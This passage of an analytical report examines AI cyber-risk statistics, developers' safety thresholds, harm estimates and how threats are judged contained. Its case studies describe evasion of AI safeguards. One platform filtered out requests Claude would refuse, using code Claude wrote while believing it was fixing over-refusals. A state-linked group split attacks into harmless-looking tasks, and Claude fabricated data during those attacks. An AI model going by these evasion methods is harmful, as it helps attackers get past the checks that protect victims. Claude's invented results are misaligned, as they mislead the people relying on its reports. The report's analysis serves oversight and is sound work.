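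The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports October figures from the IMF showing that in over 70% of cases in 2026, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers used it, 20 percentage points more than a year earlier. These figures probably come from the Zero Day Clock, which Adrian and colleagues had used for a chart of the same trend in June. The Clock's figures are similar, at 68% for 2026 and 54% for 2025.

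The IMF percentage covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. If these make up 1.5% of all published flaws, as in the Clock's data, 70% of them is about 1% of the total. For the other 99%, either no attack is known or software makers had at least some time to respond.

The Clock's numbers give a factor of about 350 (830 days divided by 2.4), not 70. The value for 2026 has also kept changing. It was 1.6 days in March, according to *Zero Day Clock*, a critique by the vulnerability researcher Jericho (2026). By August it had fallen to minus 23 hours, according to Gerlach (2026), who appears to use the same series. Once the average is negative, the change can no longer be expressed as a factor.

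The average is unstable because it is based on so few flaws. In May, the Clock had 44 flaws for 2026, or about 40 after dropping the extremes. One additional gap of 100 days among those 40 would raise the average by about 2.5 days, doubling it.

### Why the gap would shrink anyway

More seriously, the Clock's method would show a steep fall even if attackers never got any faster. By May 2026, a flaw disclosed in 2018 could have a gap of about eight years, but one disclosed in 2026 could have a gap of little more than four months. If someone first exploits the newer flaw in 2030, its four-year gap will eventually count, but it is missing from today's average.

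Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 100 flaws that attackers will eventually exploit are disclosed every 1 January. Attackers exploit 20 of them that day and the other 80 at an even rate over the next eight years. After eight years, the average gap between disclosure and exploitation is 3.2 years. After four months, attackers have exploited the first 20 and about three more, so the average gap is about nine days. Although attackers behave the same way every year, the gap appears to be over 130 times shorter for the newer flaws, and the share exploited on the day of disclosure appears to have risen from 20% to 86%.

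Record-keeping also exaggerates the early gaps. One of the Clock's main sources is a list of exploited flaws kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the Clock uses the date a flaw was added to that list as the date of exploitation. The list began only in November 2021, so a flaw that criminals started using in July 2018, a month after its disclosure, could appear to have a gap of more than three years.

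To reduce this error, the Clock searches a collection of attack code for earlier dates. But attack code can exist without anyone having used it against a victim. Jericho objects that the Clock mixes the two, because it defines its measure in one place as the time to confirmed exploitation and in another as the time until an exploit is available. He also points out that almost nobody tracked exploitation systematically in 2018, and that a flaw can become public well before its CVE entry appears. An attack between those two dates then looks as if it came before disclosure.

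Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial rival to the Clock's sources, so he has an interest in finding fault with them. But the difference is large, since he counts 89 flaws in 2024 that attackers used before disclosure, while the Clock had 320.

The rise in early exploitation is still worrying, but it is much smaller when flaws are grouped by the year of the attack than by the year of the flaw, as in the Clock's data. The security company VulnCheck, whose data the Clock also uses, found first evidence of exploitation for 884 flaws in 2025, including old ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, attackers had used almost 30% of these by the day the CVE entry appeared, up from 24%. The Clock's figure for flaws numbered in 2025 was 54%.

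The mean time to exploitation can also be much longer than the median. In October 2025 Tenable, another security company, calculated that the mean time to known exploitation was 42 days on its own list and 50 days on CISA's. The median on Tenable's list was 5 days, and a few very long gaps pulled up the mean. A hospital deciding how quickly to install a fix should pay more attention to the median, since half of these attacks had started within 5 days.

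### How much of the fall is due to AI

The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation was already falling steeply before 2021, though Tom's Hardware credited AI with cutting the average from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. The median fell from 771 days for flaws numbered in 2018 to 68 days for those numbered in 2021. Attackers must have exploited about half of the 2021 flaws within 68 days of disclosure, in most cases before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so generative AI can have had little to do with that part of the fall.

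Even the timing of the fall depends on whether it is measured in days or in relative terms. The mean fell by 828 days between 2018 and 2026, and 526 days (64%) of that fall had occurred by 2021. In relative terms, most of the fall came after 2021, because the 2021 mean was still more than 100 times the 2026 mean. Incomplete data also shorten the measured gap most in these later years. The Clock's figures therefore do not support attributing any particular percentage of the fall to AI.

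AI is still a plausible cause of some recent acceleration. Ament and colleagues used an open model to cheaply turn a published fix into an attack. Criminals who can do the same have a strong incentive to act before users install the fix.

But the Clock combines this kind of speed with attacks that use a flaw before its disclosure. In those cases, attackers have found the flaw themselves or bought it, rather than working backwards from a published fix. More such cases could mean that AI is helping attackers find flaws, or that defenders have become better at noticing secret attacks, which then lead to disclosure.

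A better indicator would give every flaw the same follow-up period. For example, analysts could publish the share of all disclosed flaws that attackers first exploited between one and 90 days after disclosure, leaving out flaws disclosed less than 90 days ago. Flaws exploited before disclosure would go into a separate series. To look for an effect of AI, analysts could compare open-source software, whose fixes anyone can read, with software whose fixes are harder to study. If attackers were using AI to turn fixes into attacks, the share should rise faster for open-source software.

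### A shared index

The Paris Peace Forum wants to combine evidence from different observers in an annual AI-Cyber Threat Index, with the first edition planned for its meeting in November 2026. The Index is meant to assess how well AI misuse works, how much capability it gives attackers and what harm follows. The Forum proposes five sources of data, each of which can move for reasons unrelated to the threat:

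| Source | Example | What could move it without a change in the threat |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers' abuse records | How often users try to get past safeguards | New detectors |
| Attack behaviour on networks and devices | The success rate of automated phishing | Security firms gaining customers in other industries |
| Data on software flaws | Daily forecasts of which flaws attackers will exploit | Faster reporting of attacks |
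| Underground markets | Prices of hacking tools and stolen access | Sellers moving to private channels |
| Records from affected sectors | Incidents at hospitals and local governments | New laws that require reporting |

These sources are most useful together when their errors are likely to have different causes. If developers catch more high-risk accounts, the price of stolen access falls and hospitals report more intrusions in the same year, a new detector at one AI company cannot explain all three changes. The evidence would be weaker if all three figures came from security firms that had just begun to label attacks as AI-enabled.

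A single overall number would hide such differences. If misuse appeared to have doubled in developers' records while incidents at hospitals had halved, an average might show only a modest rise. Publishing the five parts separately would let readers see that the two had diverged and ask why.

Contributors to the Index decide what to share, so its totals could jump when a large security firm joins. The Forum could address this by calculating each change only from organisations that contributed in both years, as retailers do when they compare sales only at shops that were open in both years.

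At the pace AISI measured in February 2026, models' time horizon for hacking would grow almost sixfold between annual editions of the Index. The Index could still show whether hospitals and small organisations were suffering more harm than the year before, but it would usually come too late to warn them about a new model.

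## Turning indicators into thresholds and risk estimates

An annual index is too infrequent to guide a developer's decisions about a model due for release next week. The developer needs to decide in advance which test results would call for which safeguards, and most companies have written thresholds for this purpose. Some researchers want to go further and estimate how much harm a model would cause, so that developers can match the safeguards to the harm.

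### Pairing an indicator with a safeguard

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) adapts methods from aviation and nuclear power. A developer first needs a risk threshold, a stated level of risk that it must not exceed. It then uses two kinds of measurement to check that it stays within that level. Key risk indicators, such as a model's success rate in simulated attacks, measure the danger, while key control indicators, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that fail, measure the safeguards. If a risk indicator reaches a set value, the matching control indicator must reach its own set value. If it can't, the developer must stop development until the safeguards improve.

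Campos and colleagues give several example risk thresholds, including a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Suppose analysts estimate that a model that completes half its runs on a certain cyber range would create a 40% annual chance of such damage if anyone could use it freely. Safeguards would have to remove three-quarters of that risk to meet the threshold. If a more capable model created an 80% chance, they would have to remove seven-eighths. The risk threshold and the model's capability together determine how effective the safeguards must be. In practice, developers have few safeguards to choose from, so they may have to limit capability instead.

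The hardest step is getting from a test result to the 40%. Campos and colleagues suggest building the test from tasks that experts have already linked to a level of risk. Over several rounds of a survey, experts would estimate which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Passing the test would then indicate that increase, but the result would be only as reliable as the experts' estimates.

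Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk threshold, as they do in aviation. The US aviation regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. AI has no equivalent, so companies decide for themselves what risk is acceptable, usually without stating it as a number.

### What the companies' thresholds say

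*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares the threshold texts of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The OpenAI wording comes from the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. The Google DeepMind wording dates from September 2025 and the Anthropic wording from April 2026.

| Threshold | What has to be true | Ability or outcome | Baseline in the wording |
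|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | The model automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or finds and exploits useful flaws | Ability | None |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Outcome | Attackers without generative AI |
| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | – | – |
| OpenAI, biology, High | The model gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Ability | Tools available in 2021 |
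| Google DeepMind, biology | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Outcome | None |
| Anthropic, biology, CB-1 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use known weapons | Ability | None |

An ability threshold is easier to test because the evidence can come from a laboratory. An outcome threshold is closer to what people care about, but it also depends on how many attackers there are and how well their targets defend themselves. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's cyber threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

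OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology stays fixed, so small increases from one model to the next add up. But the baseline will become harder to recreate as AI spreads through search engines and other ordinary tools, because a trial's control group would have to work without them.

None of these thresholds specifies a test or a passing score. OpenAI chooses tests and indicative scores when it assesses each model. Anthropic's April policy calls for "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly increase the likelihood that individuals or small teams cause a catastrophe. That month, Anthropic wrote that "many models already" gave significant help if its threshold for novel weapons was read literally. It considered the wording a poor match for the risk it had in mind and said it would probably revise the threshold. The new wording appeared in its August risk report.

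Anthropic dropped its cyber threshold before finishing it. Version 2.2 of its policy described the cyber abilities that worried the company but said the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the category. The company still tests models for hacking skills, and a separate compliance document from December 2025 has risk tiers for cyberattacks, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*.

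OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber capability in April 2026, which brought extra safeguards and a programme for vetted users. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross. A company without a threshold can still restrict a model, as Anthropic did with some of its Mythos models, but outsiders cannot check the decision against a rule.

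A company may also keep more than one set of thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers only three categories and leaves out manipulation.

### How measurable the thresholds are

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the safety policies of twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift was meaningful. OpenAI earned credit for a numerical threshold, but it concerned AI research rather than misuse. A model would meet it by producing a generation's worth of AI progress in a fifth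 of the usual time.

Scores for safeguards were lower still. No company scored above 10% for numerical targets, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts may succeed. Few companies had a measurable risk indicator and none had a clear numerical target for safeguards, so they lacked most of what Campos and colleagues recommend. No company stated its acceptable risk as a probability combined with a severity. Four companies tied for the highest score, 50%, on promising to halt development when safeguards fall short.

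These grades measure written promises, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. SaferAI conducted the review using criteria from its own framework, written by Campos and colleagues. It had also helped G42, an Emirati company that came third, to write its policy. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for every score. The finding about missing numbers depends less on SaferAI's judgement than the ranking does, because anyone can look for numbers in the policies.

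Some companies have written more specific thresholds. Magic, a small AI developer, set one of its cyber thresholds at a tenfold fall in the cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking into critical infrastructure. Meta's policy refers to flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. Both can be compared with measurements, although it is hard to estimate what an attack costs without AI.

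### Expected harm

A risk estimate puts different attacks on a common scale. For one type of attack, the expected harm in a year is:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If criminals make 1,000 attempts, 2% succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected harm is $20 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm becomes $60 million, an increase of $40 million. More attempts alone would have added $10 million, and a higher success rate alone would have added $20 million. The remaining $10 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate.

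*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* then multiplies the harm that AI adds by an exposure factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for public access. If it is 2 for open weights, the $40 million becomes $80 million. If restricting the model to vetted users lowers the factor to 0.005, the $40 million becomes $200,000.

The multiplier itself has several parts:

multiplier = access × capability kept × volume × chance of avoiding detection + leakage

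Suppose 10% of would-be attackers get past the identity checks for a restricted model. Those who do keep 80% of its capability, can make half as many attempts as with public access, and avoid detection half the time. Multiplying these gives an exposure of 2% of that from public access. If stolen accounts and other leaks add 0.5 percentage points, the total is 2.5%. Auditors could measure most of these quantities, so the formula is more useful than a general promise of "trusted access".

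### The $68 billion estimate

The paper applies this method to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. It starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year and divides that total among ten types of attack. With public access, the model would add $67.9 billion.

| Release condition | Multiplier | AI-enabled harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
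| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with stronger filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The paper takes its reference level of $1 billion from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which it describes as both defining catastrophic risk as either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Dividing $1 billion by $67.9 billion gives the paper's main result, that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

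The 1.5% is imprecise because the 90% confidence interval for the $500 billion runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The permitted exposure would be about 7% at the low end of that range and 0.7% at the high end. The researchers acknowledge that the other inputs are their own assumptions. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to make the harm add up to $500 billion, so the breakdown is not independent evidence for that total.

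About 73% of the estimated harm comes from low-skill and mid-level crime, such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware attacks on small firms. These crimes have little to do with the skills that made Mythos Preview alarming. If the model had failed every run on The Last Ones, the estimate would still be $49.9 billion, or 50 times the reference level. Phishing and account theft alone account for $19.2 billion, assuming that AI adds 20% to the number of attempts. That assumption calls for caution, because phishing counts showed no lasting surge after ChatGPT's release.

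For attacks on larger companies, the paper takes Mythos Preview's six completions in ten runs as a 60% success rate. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model started inside it. The paper also estimates the success rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of a real attack:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.084

That is about 8%, a seventh of the figure used in the total. The researchers leave the disagreement unresolved. Using the lower figure would cut the estimate by about $15 billion but still leave it far above $1 billion.

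Another choice that lowers the estimate is to count only the additional attempts that AI makes possible and assume that existing attackers gain no benefit from AI. In the earlier example, that would mean counting 500 extra attempts at a 4% success rate, or $20 million, instead of the full $40 million. If existing criminals in the paper's six lower-skill and mid-level categories also succeeded at the AI-assisted rate, the total would be about $164 billion, and the permitted exposure would be 0.6%.

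The result for vetted users is the most fragile. At $0.32 billion, it falls below the reference level only because of the multipliers the researchers chose. If real exposure were just over three times as high, vetted access would exceed that level too. The paper presents the multipliers as targets for audits, and they are better used that way than as evidence that vetted access is safe.

The comparison with the laws is also loose, because SB 53 refers to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of crime, including nearly two million successful account thefts at $10,000 each. None of those thefts would come close to the legal definition. A yearly limit of $1 billion might be a sensible policy, but it would need its own justification.

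The estimate is still useful for identifying which assumptions matter. The conclusion about public access holds across the whole range for the cost of cybercrime, and would hold even if defences stopped all low-skill and mid-level attacks except those on larger companies, since about $18 billion would remain. But it depends on AI adding attacks in roughly the proportions assumed. Incident data could be used to test that assumption, and this should be done before debating whether the limit is 1.5% or 2%.

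### A trigger that amounts to one success

The paper proposes a cyber threshold that does not depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of complete runs on The Last Ones was "distinguishable from zero", with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a number of runs set in advance. This means the lower end of the exact confidence interval must be above zero, so that the result does not depend on one lucky run.

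Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero doesn't work, because it is the same as requiring at least one success. The lower end is 0.25% with one success in ten runs, and it is still positive with one success in 1,000.

The chance of triggering the rule then depends heavily on the number of runs. A model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of triggering it in ten runs and a 63% chance in 100. Setting the number in advance prevents a developer from stopping at a convenient moment, but a developer who helps set it would have a reason to ask for few runs.

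With a threshold above zero, the interval would affect whether a model triggers the rule. If the lower end had to exceed 5%, a model would need at least three successes in ten runs. The three results published for GPT-5.5 were one, two and three completions, and only the last would have triggered the rule. The paper uses zero because any other value is harder to defend. That is a fair point, and the rule would be clear if the paper stated it as "at least one completion in ten runs".

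The burden of proof could also be reversed, so that too little testing would lead to more caution instead of less. Safeguards would apply unless testing showed that the upper end of the interval for the success rate was below 5%. To avoid them, a developer would need 72 failures in a row, which would cost about $6,000 at the $85 that AISI calculated for a long attack run with Claude Opus 4.6.

The strongest models would now always meet either version of the trigger. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had passed the paper's version three months before publication, and by December two OpenAI models had completed a much harder range. The paper allows for this by proposing higher levels for finding unknown flaws and for attacks on hardened targets, but it gives an exact trigger only for the lowest level. CyberGym is one of its candidate tests for the higher levels. GPT-5.5 had already scored 81.8% on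 the part of CyberGym that OpenAI used, although the test looked far from saturated because the best published score on the full set was about 20%.

### Why biology has no number

The same formula could apply to biological attacks, with casualties in place of dollars. The chance of success would again be the product of the chances of completing each stage, from planning and obtaining materials to laboratory work and release. But researchers have almost no past attacks from which to estimate the number of attempts, their success rate or the harm.

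Multiplying the success rates of the stages shows which kind of AI help would matter most. If a team already succeeds at planning 80% of the time, even perfect planning advice can raise its overall chance of success by only a quarter, because 100% is 1.25 times 80%. If it succeeds at a laboratory step 5% of the time, help with that step could in principle raise the overall chance twentyfold. But attackers may have more than one way to complete a stage, so blocking one route may reduce the risk by less than this calculation implies.

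*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes what a biological threshold might look like once better evidence exists. Experts would estimate the effect of AI on each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates across many scenarios. Stronger safeguards would apply if AI at least doubled the chance of success in a tenth of the scenarios and the gain came from the difficult physical stages. Nobody has published the estimates this would need.

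Anthropic has used a similar value in its own trials, treating a doubling of participants' scores as a warning sign. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and Anthropic published no confidence intervals. A result of 1.97 is therefore not meaningfully different from 2, and relaxing safeguards because it fell below 2 would mean acting on noise.

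### Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* objects to thresholds that classify a model as either risky or safe. It proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events with a probability for each link. Analysts can combine test scores, crime statistics and expert opinion in one network, and update the result when any of these changes. The paper uses phishing as its example because AI can affect several parts of it, including the wording of messages, the choice of victims and the number of attempts.

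A small invented network shows how this works. Suppose criminals use AI for 40% of phishing messages.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Message gets past the filters | 30% | 20% |
| Recipient then gives up a password | 5% | 2% |
| Both happen | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Across all messages, the chance of a theft is 0.4 × 1.5% + 0.6 × 0.4%, or 0.84%. Without AI it would be 0.4%, so AI has roughly doubled the chance. If new filters let through only 10% of the AI messages, the overall chance falls to 0.44%, and most of the increase disappears even though the AI model is as capable as before.

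The network can also be used to work backwards from a theft to the probability that AI played a part in it. Of all messages, 0.84% lead to a theft, and 0.6% were written with AI and lead to a theft, so that probability is 71%. Investigators often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI, and a network could give them a reasoned estimate if its other figures were sound.

The threshold for action could then be a probability, such as a 10% chance of $1 billion in extra losses. Analysts could see when the estimate was approaching that point. The weakness is the number of inputs. An event that depends on five yes-or-no factors needs 32 separate probabilities, one for each combination, and experts would have to guess many of them. A detailed network can make those guesses look like measurements, so it should come with a list of the inputs that change the estimate most.

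### Forecasts that depend on a test score

Another approach is to ask experts what a test result would mean for risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. If AI matched a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the estimate rose to 1.5%. With stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, it fell back to 0.4%.

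These answers link scores to harm, which the biological threshold does not do. If an epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, an increase in its annual probability from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. The forecast for safeguards also gives policymakers a rough idea of what they would gain by acting.

Such epidemics are too rare, however, for anyone to check the 1.5% estimate in a reasonable time. The experts' forecasts of AI progress can be checked, and most of them expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, when OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025. They may also have misjudged how passing the test would affect the risk. The later laboratory trial, in which AI helped novices far less than it had on written questions, suggests the estimate could be too high.

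A conditional forecast also does not isolate the effect of AI. A world in which a model matches top virologists probably also has better laboratory robots and cheaper DNA, and experts may have included the effects of those in the 1.5%. Asking the same people again after each major trial would show whether new evidence changed their minds. Asking them about outcomes that will be known within a year, such as the result of the next laboratory trial, would also help show whose forecasts about epidemics deserve more weight.

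### Fixed thresholds or discretion

With a fixed threshold, everyone knows in advance what will happen if a model crosses it, so a company under commercial pressure cannot easily explain away a bad result. But a company can train a model on similar tasks, choose favourable test settings or stop improving a score just below the threshold. Fixed thresholds also go out of date, as the trigger based on The Last Ones did before its publication.

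Discretion lets assessors use evidence that no one planned for. OpenAI could warn about GPT-6 Astra after a few days of tests, whereas a rule requiring a particular score on a finished test would have delayed the warning.

The cost of discretion is that companies can move the goalposts, and several have changed their thresholds in ways that are hard to judge from outside:

- OpenAI's first framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people working on key hacking tasks. The number later disappeared without a known explanation.
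- The 2025 version also stopped tracking persuasion, which OpenAI said did not fit its definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unpersuasive.
- xAI, the developer of Grok, put specific capability thresholds in a draft policy and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's values for cyber.
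- Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to consider weaker safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them. OpenAI's had a similar clause.

A change to a threshold may be an honest correction. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons needed new wording if many harmless uses of existing models already met the old wording. But a company that wanted to avoid the safeguards could give the same explanation. The xAI case looks worse because the company removed the numbers after a model had exceeded them.

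Safeguard requirements also leave room for discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, called the new structure more sensible but criticized the sections on safeguards for generally not stating how certain OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. Without such a standard, a company can fully respect its capability threshold and still decide that weak protection is enough.

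The law currently gives companies a reason to stay vague, because SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework but sets no common threshold for dangerous capabilities. A court could much more easily recognise that a company had broken a promise to act at a 5% success rate than a promise to act on "meaningful" risk.

A reasonable compromise is to let a fixed result trigger the safeguards automatically and allow assessors to add to them at any time. The company could remove safeguards only if it published its reasons and an outside body agreed. When it rewrites a threshold, it could apply both the old and new versions to its next model and publish both results. If the model crossed only the old one, outsiders would know that the new wording had made the difference.

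## How analysts judge that a threat has been contained

Before a company relaxes its extra safeguards or stops watching for a particular attacker, it has to judge that the threat is contained. Containment means that a named threat can no longer cause harm above a stated level for a stated period. Companies are rarely that specific in their announcements, and more often say they have "disrupted" an operation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how the company's investigators work, describes disruption as banning the accounts involved to cut off access to Claude. A disrupted operation may therefore continue with another company's model, or return to Claude under a new name.

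### Four meanings of "contained"

Someone who calls a threat contained may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The actor was stopped | The person or group has given up or can no longer try | An arrest, or a search of several companies' records that finds no return |
| The method was blocked | The technique fails, whoever tries it | Repeated attempts by skilled testers, including variations on the original |
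| The capability is out of reach | People with bad intent cannot get equivalent help anywhere | Access records for the restricted model, and tests of every rival or open model that could replace it |
| The harm is limited | Damage stays below a stated level even if attempts continue | Reports from victims and network owners |

A threat can meet one test of containment without meeting the others. A gang's jailbreak may still circulate after police arrest the gang, and a gang still at large may find another jailbreak after a developer fixes the first.

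The number of banned accounts does not establish any of the four. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June. Like other counts of misuse, that figure partly depends on how hard the company looks, and it rises when the same people keep opening new accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI laboratories that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. An operation of that size could lose 1,000 accounts and keep 96% of its capacity.

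A high block rate is also weak evidence that a method has been contained when attackers can find out which attempts succeed and repeat them. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for making Claude reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but even a 99.9% failure rate would have left 12 that worked, and the laboratory went on to use the successful tricks in a larger campaign.

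### The reseller who came back

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military institute. Such research can also lead to vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The case is therefore not proven misuse, but it does test whether Anthropic could cut off a group it was worried about.

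The request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service with zero data retention, which keeps no record of what users write. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, and partners helped take down the networks that relayed the traffic. Anthropic also informed governments and other affected AI developers.

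The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists still reached Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. The platform now sent biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, and before each new version went live, an automated test checked that requests Claude would refuse no longer reached Claude. Claude had written much of the code for this, believing it was fixing excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

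Anthropic had blocked part of the actor's method but had not stopped the actor, since the bans caused a delay of only a few days. The relay networks went down, but other routes replaced them. The filter stopped all exchanges connected with the original grant requests, but it did not stop Claude from later helping to edit materials that described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains.

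The researchers also still had access to the capability, because rival models answered the requests that Claude refused. Anthropic does not say how good those answers were, so switching models may have hindered the researchers a lot or not at all. There is also no evidence about whether the bans limited any harm. Nobody has reported harm, but a research project would be unlikely to cause visible harm within a few months, whatever its purpose.

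It is true that Claude did not write the original application, but that is a narrow claim. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had "blocked" the scientists, which could easily suggest much more. Anthropic could have honestly reported a success if it had stopped investigating in May, and the operator's return is public only because the company continued and published what it found.

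### GTG-1002 and the limits of a ban

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and links to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Over ten days Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

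The break-ins happened before this response, so their small number is not evidence that it limited the harm. Claude's mistakes probably did more to limit the harm. Claude sometimes invented data or claimed to have passwords that did not work, so the spies had to check its results.

Some of the harm may have continued after the bans. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams lasting access to victims' networks, which those teams could keep using without Claude. Only the victims could shut them out, by finding and removing whatever the group had left behind, and no public source shows whether they did.

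It is also unclear whether GTG-1002 stopped operating. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it could not tell whether the group had stopped or moved to another model. Malpedia, a library of research on malicious software, has an entry for the 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), that also lists groups named in the September 2026 report. GTG-1002 is not on that list, but this is weak evidence that it stopped, because the list also omits GTG-20006, the Russian group that is one of the 2026 report's main cases, and Anthropic has changed how it numbers groups.

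The method clearly was not contained, because by September 2026 the spies' approach of letting software steer Claude through an attack had spread to other kinds of attacker. The spies had relied mostly on free, publicly available hacking tools, so banning their accounts did nothing to stop others from copying the approach. They had also posed as staff of a security firm and divided their attacks into tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Anthropic improved its filters in response, which may have made that pretext less effective.

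### Mythos and the forum users

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to keep a capability out of reach by offering Claude Mythos Preview only to a consortium of technology companies (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, 2026). According to Willison, the aim was to give the software industry time to prepare (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). This kind of containment is temporary by design, since AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind in hacking.

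Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) described a handful of members of a private online forum who gained unauthorized access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where the model was. They reportedly still had access two weeks later.

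The group had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks, and Anthropic's September report found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos models. The harm may therefore have stayed low even though people Anthropic had not approved had access to the capability. The restriction was still worthwhile, because a handful of intruders is a much smaller risk than public access. The claim that only approved partners could use the model was false. A more modest claim, such as that fewer than 100 other people had used it, might have been true and could have been checked against access records.

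### When an Ebola outbreak is over

Public health has a much more explicit rule for deciding that a danger has passed. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2014) recommends declaring an Ebola outbreak over only after 42 days without a new case, which is twice the maximum of 21 days that the disease takes to appear after infection. If doctors missed a patient, the second 21 days give them a chance to notice anyone that patient infected.

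Surveillance continues after an outbreak is declared over. When Liberia reached the 42 days in June 2016, it began another 90 days of heightened surveillance, according to WHO's *End of the most recent Ebola virus disease outbreak in Liberia* (2016). This was warranted because the virus had returned twice by the end of 2015, after WHO first declared the country free of Ebola in May of that year. In *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia* (January 2016), WHO said it expected more flare-ups.

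The rule did not account for places in the body where the virus can persist. World Economic Forum's *What you need to know about the world's worst-ever Ebola outbreak* (2016) reports that medical experts blamed the new Liberian cases on sexual transmission, because the virus survives in semen for longer than 21 days. It can apparently survive much longer than anyone had assumed, since African News Agency's *42-day countdown to clear DRC, Guinea of Ebola begins* notes that a 2021 outbreak in Guinea had genetic links to the epidemic that ended in 2016.

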